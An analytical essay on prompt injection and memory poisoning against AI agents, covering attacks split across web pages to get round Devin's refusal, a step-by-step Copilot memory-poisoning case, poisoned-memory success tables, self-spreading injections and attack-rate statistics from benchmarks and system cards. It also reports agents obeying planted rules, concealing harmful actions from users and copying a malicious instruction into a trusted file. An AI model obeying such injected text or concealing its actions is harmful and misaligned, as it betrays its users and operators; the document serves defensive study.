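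Suppose a conversation can continue in ten meaningfully different ways at each turn. After six turns there are one million possible paths. Testing each path once, at one minute per test, would take nearly two years, and each path needs more than one test because its outcome can vary. Ten is also a very low estimate for a system that accepts any sentence in any language.

Engineers can make the task finite by sorting paths into groups that need the same rule. For the office assistant, they could sort by:

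- the source of the newest text (the employee, a colleague or an outsider);
- the state of the session (no outside text so far, outside text in the context window, or a saved note based on outside text);
- the action the assistant is about to take (answering, searching, saving a note, sending mail or paying).

This gives 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 groups, few enough for a team to choose a rule for each. One rule might require confirmation for any payment to a new account once the context window contains outside text. The rule applies regardless of the invoice's language or whether it arrived at turn two or turn five. Software only has to update the session's state after each turn, not store the whole sequence of turns.

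Grouping ignores what the text means. A supplier who really has changed banks and a thief who pretends to be that supplier end up in the same group, so the rule for both has to be strict enough to stop the thief. Grouping also relies on accurate records. If the software loses the record that a saved note came from an outsider's email, it will put the conversation in the wrong group.

Test designers also face a large number of combinations. Chang and colleagues use nine dimensions with two categories each, which gives 512 combinations, so they check pairs of dimensions instead. There are 36 pairs with four combinations each, or 144 in total. The nine benchmarks they examined leave 19 of these 144 untested, and 15 of the 19 combine two of the less common properties, such as being split, conditional or designed to change the agent's memory. Checking pairs is a sensible shortcut, but it can miss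 an attack that depends on three properties at once.

### Harm split across several inputs

The programming agent Devin at first refused the instructions that later led it to expose its files on the internet, according to Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*. Rehberger then split the instructions between two web pages. Those on the first page were to start a web server for Devin's files and visit the second page. Those on the second were to open the server to the internet and pass on its address. Devin followed both sets without objection.

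Each half of the attack could have a legitimate purpose. Devin's tool for opening a server to the internet, for example, lets users try out a website Devin has built. To catch the attack, a scanner that checks one page at a time would have to flag an ordinary programming step.

This was one researcher's demonstration, and he doesn't say how many attempts it took, but it shows that a model's refusal of a complete request is poor evidence of how it will treat the parts. Rehberger reported the problem to Cognition, Devin's maker, on 6 April 2025. Cognition acknowledged the report but didn't answer his later questions. He published the attack about four months later, on 8 August according to Willison's *The Summer of Johann*.

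He recommended that users approve such actions somewhere outside the chat, since an injection can influence what the model writes there.

A dishonest user can also split a request over several turns. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) mentions Crescendo, a jailbreak that starts with harmless questions and gradually works up to a harmful one. This is not indirect injection, because the user is the attacker, but it defeats message-by-message checks for the same reason.

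### Instructions that wait for a condition

An attacker can also plant an instruction that takes effect later. For example, if a request to make a payment triggers the instruction, testing the system only with requests for summaries will not reveal it.

Chang and colleagues point out that an attacker can also make the harmful step look more natural by choosing a condition that matches the user's topic. An instruction to change an account number seems out of place in a conversation about holidays, but much less so when the employee is discussing payments.

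Rehberger uses a variant he calls delayed tool invocation. The planted text makes the assistant end its answer with a question, and the user's reply triggers the action. By then the newest message is from the user, so a safeguard that checks for recent user involvement may let the action through. He says this sometimes bypasses security controls but more often overcomes the model's tendency to refuse.

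### From a document to a stored rule

A condition can outlast the conversation if the agent saves it. Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in what an agent stores and reuses later. Rehberger demonstrated it against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which has a tool for saving notes about its user. The attack had four steps:

1. The user uploads a biography of Albert Einstein, which has an instruction buried in the middle, and asks for a summary.
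2. Copilot writes a normal summary and asks whether it was helpful.
3. The user answers. The planted condition covers both "yes" and "no", so either answer makes Copilot save a rule.
4. In a later conversation, the software puts the saved rule into the context window. When the user mentions a password, Copilot displays a preview of a web page, and the preview requests a file from the attacker's server. The address of that request contains the password.

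The user received the summary she wanted, so she had little reason to be suspicious. The biography was no longer in the model's context window by the fourth step.

Administrators would have had trouble investigating. Microsoft's documentation still said in April 2026 that changes to memory didn't appear in the audit logs, even though the company had turned the memory feature on by default. In another of Rehberger's demonstrations, the visible sign of a change was a small "Memory updated" notice under the user's message. An injection could also delete notes, which would help an attacker remove evidence.

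Microsoft reported the memory flaws as fixed in December 2025 and closed the route for leaking data in March 2026. Rehberger believes the memory fix consists of more training and better filtering of incoming content. If so, poisoned notes are less likely but still possible. He suggests that assistants save notes automatically only when the user's original message clearly asks for it, and otherwise propose the note to the user first.

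A related flaw affected the consumer version, Copilot Personal, until Microsoft patched it in August 2026. The United Nations University warns that the planted notes survived password changes, sign-outs and switches to another device. Those measures work against an intruder who has logged in to the account, which this attacker never did.

### How untrusted text comes back as trusted

The software can record that the biography's text came from a file when the user uploads it. But when the saved rule returns to the context window, it appears among the notes about the user, with nothing to connect it to the file. Chang and colleagues warn that a defence may restrict what an untrusted document can do and still miss the rule, which "may later re-enter the context as trusted guidance".

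Gadgil and colleagues compare this to cross-site scripting, an old web attack in which an attacker gets a website to run her code in a visitor's browser. In the reflected version, the visitor sends the attacker's code to the site, for example by following a prepared link, and the site returns it to the visitor's browser. In the stored version, the site saves the code and serves it to everyone who opens the page.

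A model often rewrites a conversation before the agent's software saves it to memory. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) studies this step using instructions based on Mem0, a memory system for agents. Under these instructions, a model turns the conversation into short declarative statements, each labelled as a fact, preference, intention, rule or other. The format has no field for who made the statement. The instructions limit the model to messages from the user and the assistant, but if the assistant has summarized a stranger's document, its messages can contain the stranger's claims.

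Suppose a thief sends a company an invoice that lists a new bank account for its printing supplier. The assistant includes the change in its summary, and the memory system saves "The company pays for printing through account X." A month later, the thief sends another invoice, and an employee asks the assistant to pay it if the account matches its records. The assistant checks the invoice against its saved note and finds a match, because both account numbers came from the thief.

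Judging a note by how believable it sounds doesn't solve this. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that an attacker can earn a high score from such a system by writing confidently. It proposes combining two scores, one for the note's origin and one for its content, and using the lower:

trust = min(origin, content)

If an email from a stranger scores 0.2 for origin and 0.9 for content, the note gets 0.2. Any later note that relies on it must inherit the low score, or the warning would disappear the next time the note is rewritten. This keeps the record of sources that the 45 groups need. It also gives a low score to a genuine change of bank account, so someone still has to call the supplier.

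### How often memory poisoning works

A poisoned memory works only if the system stores it and retrieves it in a later conversation, and the model then acts on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each of these three stages separately.

The study paired documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories that an attacker might want to plant, making 700 pairs. One model wrote attack templates and another criticized the ones that failed, until a template worked across many documents. The attacker could not see or edit the memory directly and took no part in the later conversation.

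The researchers then opened new conversations for 400 of the false memories, without the original document. Half of the requests in these conversations were related to the false memory. The table shows the results for cases where the memory was meant to change what an agent does, a separate program managed the memory, and the later request was related to it.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Used, if retrieved |
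|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

Multiplying the rates in a row gives a rough estimate of the chance that the whole attack works. For Claude this is 0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 3%, and for DeepSeek it is about 63%. The paper's end-to-end figures range from 3.0% to 66.0%. The 60% to 89% range highlighted in the abstract covers only the last column, which assumes that the system has already stored and retrieved the memory.

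Models differ most at the storage stage, where the surrounding software also affects the results. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of these false memories and Claude stored 6.5%. GPT-5.5 stored fewer when the researchers gave it the document and memory formats of a rival's product. Claude's rate was low mainly for memories that lead to actions, and it stored 64.2% of those that only changed its opinions or style.

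Unrelated requests rarely trigger the attack, with end-to-end success of at most 5%, but the attacker doesn't need them to. A false note about bank accounts can do harm if it comes up when the employee pays someone, even if it never comes up while she plans a meeting.

The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, the results show that the method also works on real products, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

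Warnings in the system message helped, but unevenly. One automatically refined warning cut the share of false preferences and beliefs that Kimi stored from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the share rose to 64.6% after the attacking model had practised against the warning. With a simpler warning combined with spotlighting, Kimi stored 3.4% before the attacker practised and 3.0% after, while DeepSeek stored 68.2% and 56.4%.

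### What agents do with a rule already in memory

Gadgil and colleagues started with the malicious rule already in a file that the agent trusts, which is where Pulipaka's first stage ends. They set up a workspace for a fictional software engineer and tested two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The planted rules told the agent to expose a private key, to install an outdated package with known security flaws, or to recommend a particular credit card. Each rule was in a different file, so the researchers caution against comparing the rules' success rates.

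In one experiment, the agent did a relevant task, an unrelated one and then another relevant one, with its files carried over from each task to the next. The table averages the results across the three rules, with ten trials for each.

| Model | Attack worked | Rule still in memory at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 50.0% |
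| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Opus resisted better than Haiku or GPT-5.5 but almost never removed the rule. In the credit card case, it ignored the rule, told the user that it looked like an injection, and asked whether to delete it. The rule remained in nine of ten trials. Asking first is reasonable for an agent editing someone's files, but it leaves the rule in place for the next session, which may use a weaker model.

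GPT-5.2's low score is partly misleading. The model never installed the outdated package, but it treated the instruction as legitimate, and in one case it moved the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace and told the user to install the package.

An attack can also become more effective from one session to the next. Haiku exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones. The researchers attribute the increase to the code Haiku wrote in the first session, which made the same code look normal in the second. However, ten trials is a small sample, and Haiku's rate was 80% in a separate run of effectively the same first session, so only large differences in these results mean much.

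In preliminary attempts, Gadgil and colleagues could not easily use outside text to make the agents overwrite their own files with a malicious rule, even though the workspace instructions encouraged the agents to save anything useful without asking. Pulipaka and colleagues had far more success, but they spent much more effort on the wording and targeted memory tools designed to collect facts about a user. A model may treat a file of standing instructions as more privileged than a list of preferences. Malicious rules can also enter such a file when programmers copy it from a public website, as they often do, and they may not read every line.

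Other tests also show that the design of the memory matters. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents which save and retrieve notes more aggressively are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a single poisoned observation could affect later sessions, but the size of the effect varied substantially between memory systems.

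Microsoft (2026) reports numerous attempts outside the laboratory to make AI assistants remember a company as the one to recommend. The instruction is in a link behind a button on a web page, and clicking the button opens the assistant with the instruction already filled in. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* puts the number of companies in the dozens. These counts of attempts don't show how many assistants saved the recommendation or how many customers acted on it.

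### Spread between agents

If the office assistant can send mail that other companies' agents read, an injection could copy itself from one agent to the next. A malicious email would include instructions to forward the whole message to the assistant's contacts. Each contact's agent would then receive it from a known business partner instead of a stranger.

*MEMORY Wins All* (2026) summarizes two experiments with attacks that spread between agents. In Prompt Infection, a malicious prompt replicates itself across connected agents. In Mind Viruses, agents that have adopted a goal persuade others to write it into their own memories. The wording can change at every step, so a filter that looks for copies of a known message would probably miss this second kind of attack.

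There is also evidence that agents can affect one another without an attacker. In AISI's July incident, some agents reused material that earlier ones had left online. In *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, Microsoft's red team treats communication failures between agents as a new category because they don't occur in AI systems without agents.

A large outbreak among ordinary companies' agents is still conjecture. Whether one would grow depends on how many other agents each compromised agent compromises on average:

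*R* = *n* × *p*

Here *n* is the number of new agents a compromised agent contacts, and *p* is the chance that the message compromises each of them. In an invented example, an assistant writes to 20 other agents. If *p* is 3%, *R* is 0.6, and the attack dies out after compromising 2.5 agents on average, including the first. If *p* is 10%, *R* is 2, and the number of newly compromised agents doubles at each step until the attack runs out of new agents to compromise.

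Nobody knows *p* for a realistic mixture of companies, models and filters. It may be low, since an injection written for one agent might need tools that another doesn't have. Memory could raise *R*, because an agent that has saved the instruction can keep sending it for weeks. An operator can lower *n* without knowing *p*. For example, if the assistant may write to only five new contacts without approval, *R* is 0.5 even at a *p* of 10%.

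### When nobody is attacking

The same features of conversation can cause harm even when everyone involved is honest. Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling for AI lists over-reliance, erosion of trust and persuasive but incorrect answers alongside prompt injection.

Over-reliance means accepting an agent's output without the checking it needs. It is related to approval fatigue but doesn't require a stream of requests. An employee who has received 50 correct invoice totals from an assistant has fairly good reason to believe the next one. The assistant writes wrong totals as fluently as right ones, so she can't tell from the tone when one is wrong.

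Open conversation also invites people to use the assistant for things nobody designed it to do. A web shop has no field for legal questions, but an employee can ask the office assistant whether she can cancel a contract without a penalty. The assistant has the contract in its files and will probably try to answer. The company may have tested it thoroughly on invoices but never on contract law. Checking permissions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the assistant only reads a file it is allowed to read and replies to the person who asked.

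Memory can make a model's answers less accurate. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. On questions of objective fact, one model answered 49.12% correctly with no memory and 30.62% with the full record of earlier dialogue. The benchmark focuses on situations where memory misleads a model, so the drop in everyday use may be smaller.

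A mistake can then follow the same path as a planted instruction. Suppose the assistant misreads the limit in the printing contract as 9,000 euros instead of 900. The employee is busy and replies "fine, thanks", so the memory system saves the limit as a fact she confirmed. When an invoice for 4,000 euros arrives in November, the assistant pays it because it is within the saved limit. A filter for malicious instructions would have found nothing, but if the saved note had recorded its source, the assistant could have gone back to check the contract.

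## What security means when behaviour is a matter of probability

Once the web shop looks up prices in its own database, an altered price fails every time. Developers of language models can rarely block every injection, but they can make injections succeed less often. In July 2026, Anthropic published a system card, the report a developer releases with a new model, for Claude Opus 5. In one test, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5.

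Security engineers have always accepted some probability of failure. For example, a random guess at a 128-bit encryption key has a one in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of being right, which engineers can calculate from the key's length. Researchers have to try attacks to estimate how often a model will obey an injection, because nobody can calculate that rate, and their estimate covers only attacks like the ones they tried.

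### What a small rate adds up to

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability *p* of 1% of succeeding, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Better training might reduce *p* to 0.1%, which cuts that chance to about 10%. The attacker can raise it back to about 63% by making 1,000 attempts, which costs almost nothing by email.

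Rare failures also add up in a large service, even when no one tries to cause them. Microsoft warns that a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global deployment. At five billion interactions a day, it would occur 5,000 times. An office assistant that handles 400 messages a day would show the same behaviour about once every seven years.

A test with no successful attacks only puts an upper limit on the success rate. If the true success rate is 1%, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A tester who sees no success in 300 attempts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. After *n* attempts without a success, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so it would take about three million attempts to show that the rate is below one in a million.

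Even this limit applies only to attacks of the kind tested. All 40 of Chang and colleagues' original AgentDojo attacks failed, which puts the success rate for such attacks below about 7%, but 17.5% of the rewritten versions worked.

### When attempts are not independent

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for an older model. Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, and its results show where the formula fails.

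| Attempts | Success predicted by the formula | Success measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% (starting value) | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent does 100 kinds of task. An attack never works on 90 of them and works 10% of the time on the other ten. The average rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on each kind of task would succeed at least once on about ten of them, while the formula predicts 63.

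One of Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 showed this pattern. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%, and all of them were in the same scenario. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, about nine scenarios would have had at least one successful attack. A company whose agent mostly does the vulnerable task faces a success rate of about 7.5%, so the published average would badly understate its risk.

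Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. When they later reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who reuses a text that has already worked should therefore expect a success rate closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

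She can also put that text on a public page, where every agent that visits will read it. If 5,000 failures a day happen by chance, they are scattered over many users and tasks, and most may be harmless. But if one attack causes them, all 5,000 could be payments to the same thief.

### How researchers measure the rate

AgentDojo, developed at ETH Zurich, was an early benchmark (a shared set of tests for comparing systems) for injections against agents. It simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Each test gives the agent a legitimate task and plants a competing task in the data it reads. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* explains that the benchmark measures usefulness as well as resistance. Measuring both matters because an agent that refused every request would resist every injection but be useless.

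In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed that an attack success rate depends heavily on who writes the attacks. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time against an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK's AISI then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target's work.

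CAISI also repeated attacks on five malicious tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Most benchmarks at the time allowed one attempt, although few real attackers would stop after one.

Defences have had the same problem as models. Dziemian and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences whose reported attack success rate had been 0%.

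Dziemian and colleagues analysed the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (IPIArena), a competition in which people acted as adaptive attackers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. To succeed, an attempt usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and give the user an answer that concealed it. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

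Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. This understates the models' vulnerability in one respect, because the rates count every attempt, including early experiments by beginners. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and one of them might succeed considerably more often than 0.5% of the time.

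The same model can have very different rates, depending on what a test counts. These are all for Claude Opus 4.5:

| What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts in the competition that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Attacks that had beaten some model in the competition and beat this one when rerun | 2.5% |
| Single strong attacks that succeeded in the benchmark reported by The Decoder | 4.7% |
| Scenarios in the competition that at least one participant broke | 35% |
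| Success within 100 attempts in the benchmark reported by The Decoder | 63% |

The 2.5% also depends on where the attacks came from. Most of those in the rerun had beaten weaker models, and such attacks seldom work on stronger ones. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. A developer could make a strong model look almost invulnerable by testing it with attacks written for a weak one.

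### Injection results in recent system cards

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives separate figures for different kinds of work. The table shows results with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. The extra safeguards are probes that inspect incoming text for injections. Browsing also has a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Type of work | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with extra safeguards |
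|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The Decoder reported the zero in the last row under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, since attackers had broken 81 of the same scenarios with Opus 4.8 when it ran without the extra safeguards. However, by the 3/*n* rule, the true share of breakable scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, even though none of the 129 tested were broken. Attackers can also look for situations unlike any of the 129, and they can make more than ten attempts. The test measured the model and its safeguards together, so the zero is weak evidence of how Opus 5 would perform in another company's browser agent.

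Attack success rates for one type of work don't carry over to another. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Anthropic also compared its models with competitors' on a newer set of 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and tested the others through their public services, which may include safeguards, so the difference would, if anything, favour the competitors.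 But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison and chose which results to publish.

OpenAI's newer figures are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol's robustness as 99.99% against direct attacks on its instruction hierarchy and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the second figure is the share of attacks that failed, about one in 35 succeeded. Whether that is good depends on how strong the attacks were and how many attempts each attacker had.

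Independent testing has increased. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's competition between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a public contest with prizes for attacks on complete agent products, which should give more realistic results than tests of the model alone. Gray Swan has since started a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's openly available Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference between the models, but a gap as small as 2.3% versus 2.0% on two different tests would not be meaningful.

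### Counting attacks and counting kinds of attack

The measured success rate of the same attacks can vary with the scoring method. *INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026, used both a language model and programmed checks to decide which attacks had succeeded. The language model counted 19.6% as successes and the programmed checks 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of only 3.2%, but *INFUSE* warns against reading this as resistance, because many of the model's runs hit a spending limit and stopped early, giving the attacks less time to work.

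A model that scores well on one test may not do so on another. In Anthropic's coding scenarios, 0.31% of injection attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in technical documents that a model used to write compliance paperwork. There, 10.7% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, which was still the lowest rate among the five models tested.

A large number of attacks can also make testing look more thorough than it is. Researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH universities compared two automated attack tools, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried unfamiliar attacks on both copies. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger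 collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy on 11.

The researchers say this is because the tools tend to find one trick and reword it thousands of times. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose tasks they already knew to be vulnerable. But the pattern appeared in three of their four comparisons, which is a good reason to ask a vendor how many different techniques its "thousands of attacks" contain.

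A benchmark can also contain many attacks but cover few kinds of attack. Of the nine benchmarks that Chang and colleagues examined, LLMail-Inject has 208,095 distinct attacks but only four attack scenarios. All nine benchmarks leave 13% of the possible pairs of attack properties untested, and this rises to 42% for pairs of two less common properties. An attacker can deliberately choose one of these untested combinations.

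### Whether impact should come before likelihood

Risk managers traditionally rank threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft argues that this doesn't work for systems at massive scale, because multiplying a severe impact by a tiny probability "often creates false comfort". It recommends setting priorities by impact alone and using likelihood to choose the response. Rare but severe failures may need human review, while frequent ones need automated controls.

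The example of one failure in a million doesn't really show that multiplication is wrong. It shows that people leave out the number of interactions. With that number included, the formula for expected loss becomes:

*n* × *p* × *D*

Here *n* is the number of interactions a day, and *p* and *D* are again the chance of a failure and the damage it does. With five billion interactions a day, even a one-in-a-million chance of failure gives an expected daily damage 5,000 times that of one failure. For the office assistant with 400 messages a day, the same formula correctly gives a much smaller risk.

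Ranking failures by impact alone can waste effort. Suppose the assistant makes a mistaken payment of 50,000 euros once every ten years, and ten 20-euro mistakes every working day. The large mistake costs an average of 5,000 euros a year and the small ones about 50,000. A team that always starts with the most severe failure would leave the more expensive problem until last.

Microsoft's advice is easier to justify when someone is attacking. Past frequency may be a reasonable guide to how often the 50,000-euro mistake will happen, but *p* for an attack can change as soon as somebody finds a more effective text, as it did when CAISI's figure rose from 11% to 81% without any change to the model. The possible damage changes much less, because the operator controls the agent's tools and permissions, so impact is the more reliable number to plan with. An average loss is also of little use to a company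 that may not survive a single incident, such as a leak of all its customers' records.

The same reasoning weakens the second half of the advice. A company that relies on human review because an attack is rare could still face thousands of cases in an afternoon from one successful text, far more than its reviewers could handle. Severe actions also need an automatic limit, such as a daily cap on payments, even if nobody has seen the attack work.

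Microsoft may not mean its rule to be absolute, since its *Complete AI threat modeling* tells teams to use both impact and likelihood to plan their response. The company also describes residual risk as "an expected property of non-determinism", but non-determinism is only part of the explanation. A model that always gave the same answer to the same input could still follow an injected instruction, and it would do so every time it received that input.

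### What attackers do outside the laboratory

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google searched an archive of the open web, which covers two to three billion pages a month, and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. This relative increase doesn't show how common the injections are. The search covered static sites such as blogs and forums but left out social media. It also counted attempts, and a page doesn't show whether any agent obeyed the injection.

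Many of the injections were jokes or harmless requests, such as an instruction for agents to write like a bird. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes a similar mixture that the security company Forcepoint found in its own search. Of the ten examples Forcepoint published, one only instructed agents to credit a consultant and recommend his services. Others instructed them to delete files, obtain secret access keys or make a $5,000 payment through PayPal.

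Neither company found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspects that organised tools were involved. Forcepoint searched for phrases common in injections, so it was more likely to find crude attacks than careful ones.

The security company Zscaler found a website that posed as documentation for a programming library and told visiting agents to buy a licence with cryptocurrency. To test whether agents would obey, Zscaler gave one a browser and a payment tool and ran it with 26 different models, according to SC Media. The agent made the payment when running on four of them: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test shows that a real attack could work on models that people use, but it doesn't mean that an agent has a 15% chance of paying, because people don't use the 26 models equally.

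There is no sign that the attack worked outside the test. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site demanded. The site asked for only a few dollars, which Zscaler suspects was meant to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

Zscaler also tested a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but no model did so when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison. Both models had resisted the payment scam, so which models look vulnerable depends on the attack and on what else they can check.

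### Why there are few recorded incidents

OWASP (2026) says it based the latest edition of its list of risks for language-model applications on thousands of real incidents. Practitioners again ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten by incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

OWASP's explanation is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible for large companies such as Microsoft, where EchoLeak had to get past several safeguards. It is less convincing for the many smaller companies that connect an agent to their email without a security team. The explanation is also hard to test, because OWASP treats a low count as a sign of good defence, but a high count would also have seemed to confirm the danger.

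People may also be missing injections or recording them as something else. IPIArena's participants concealed thousands of successful attacks from the simulated user. If an injection makes an agent leak a customer list, the company may report a data leak and never find the cause. OWASP ranks disclosure of sensitive information second and says that practitioners' concern about it closely matches the incidents. Some of those incidents could have begun with an injection.

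A simpler explanation is that criminals haven't had much reason to use injections yet. They can already steal money with fake invoices and stolen passwords, and until recently few agents could make payments. Google and Forcepoint found crude texts, and Zscaler found no matching payments in the wallet it examined, as one would expect if attackers were still experimenting. If so, the low count could rise quickly as more companies give agents access to money.

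Practitioners may overestimate the risk of prompt injection. Researchers publish alarming demonstrations, security companies have products to sell, and vendors often fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. By contrast, misinformation from language models is among the most frequent causes of incidents by OWASP's count but ranks only seventh, perhaps because wrong answers are less dramatic to present at conferences.

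The available data can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, researchers would need to know how many agents read outside text, what those agents can do, and how many attempts succeed. The experiments show that determined attackers can succeed, and the incident counts give some reason to think that few have seriously tried, so those counts would be a poor basis for deciding how much power to give a new agent.

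### Scoring severity

Software vendors usually rate a vulnerability from 0 to 10 with a standard called CVSS. The rating depends on fixed questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much data she can obtain. Assessors can still disagree, as Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database did over EchoLeak. CVSS has a category for attacks that are hard to carry out, but it doesn't include a success rate, so an injection that works once in 500 attempts could get the same score as one that works every time.

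Severity also depends on what the attacker wants. The five malicious tasks in CAISI's repeated tests ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate of 57% covers all five tasks. CAISI notes that data theft had a low success rate but still deserves attention because of the damage it could cause. Running a malicious program had both a high success rate and a high potential for damage.

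The agent's tools matter at least as much. A public score for the model can't reflect them, so each operator has to work out what a successful injection could do in its own system.

### What counts as a vulnerability

People also disagree about whether a successful injection is a vulnerability. In IPIArena, 63 successful attacks were nearly identical versions of one template, which presented the task as a simulation with special controls. The template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Someone could count this as 63 vulnerabilities, as nine, or as one weakness that all the models share. A developer might count none, because everyone knows that language models sometimes obey injections.

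Calling an injection template a vulnerability is useful because it creates a public record of the problem and makes somebody responsible for fixing it, as happened with EchoLeak. But marking that record "fixed" could mislead customers. If the developer trains the model to reject the template, an attacker may only need to reword it.

Context causes further disputes. Chang and colleagues show that the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate request, depending on what the user asked for. A researcher may report that an agent followed instructions in a document, and the vendor may reply that the agent is supposed to do that. Without the user's exact request and the operator's rules, neither can prove the other wrong.

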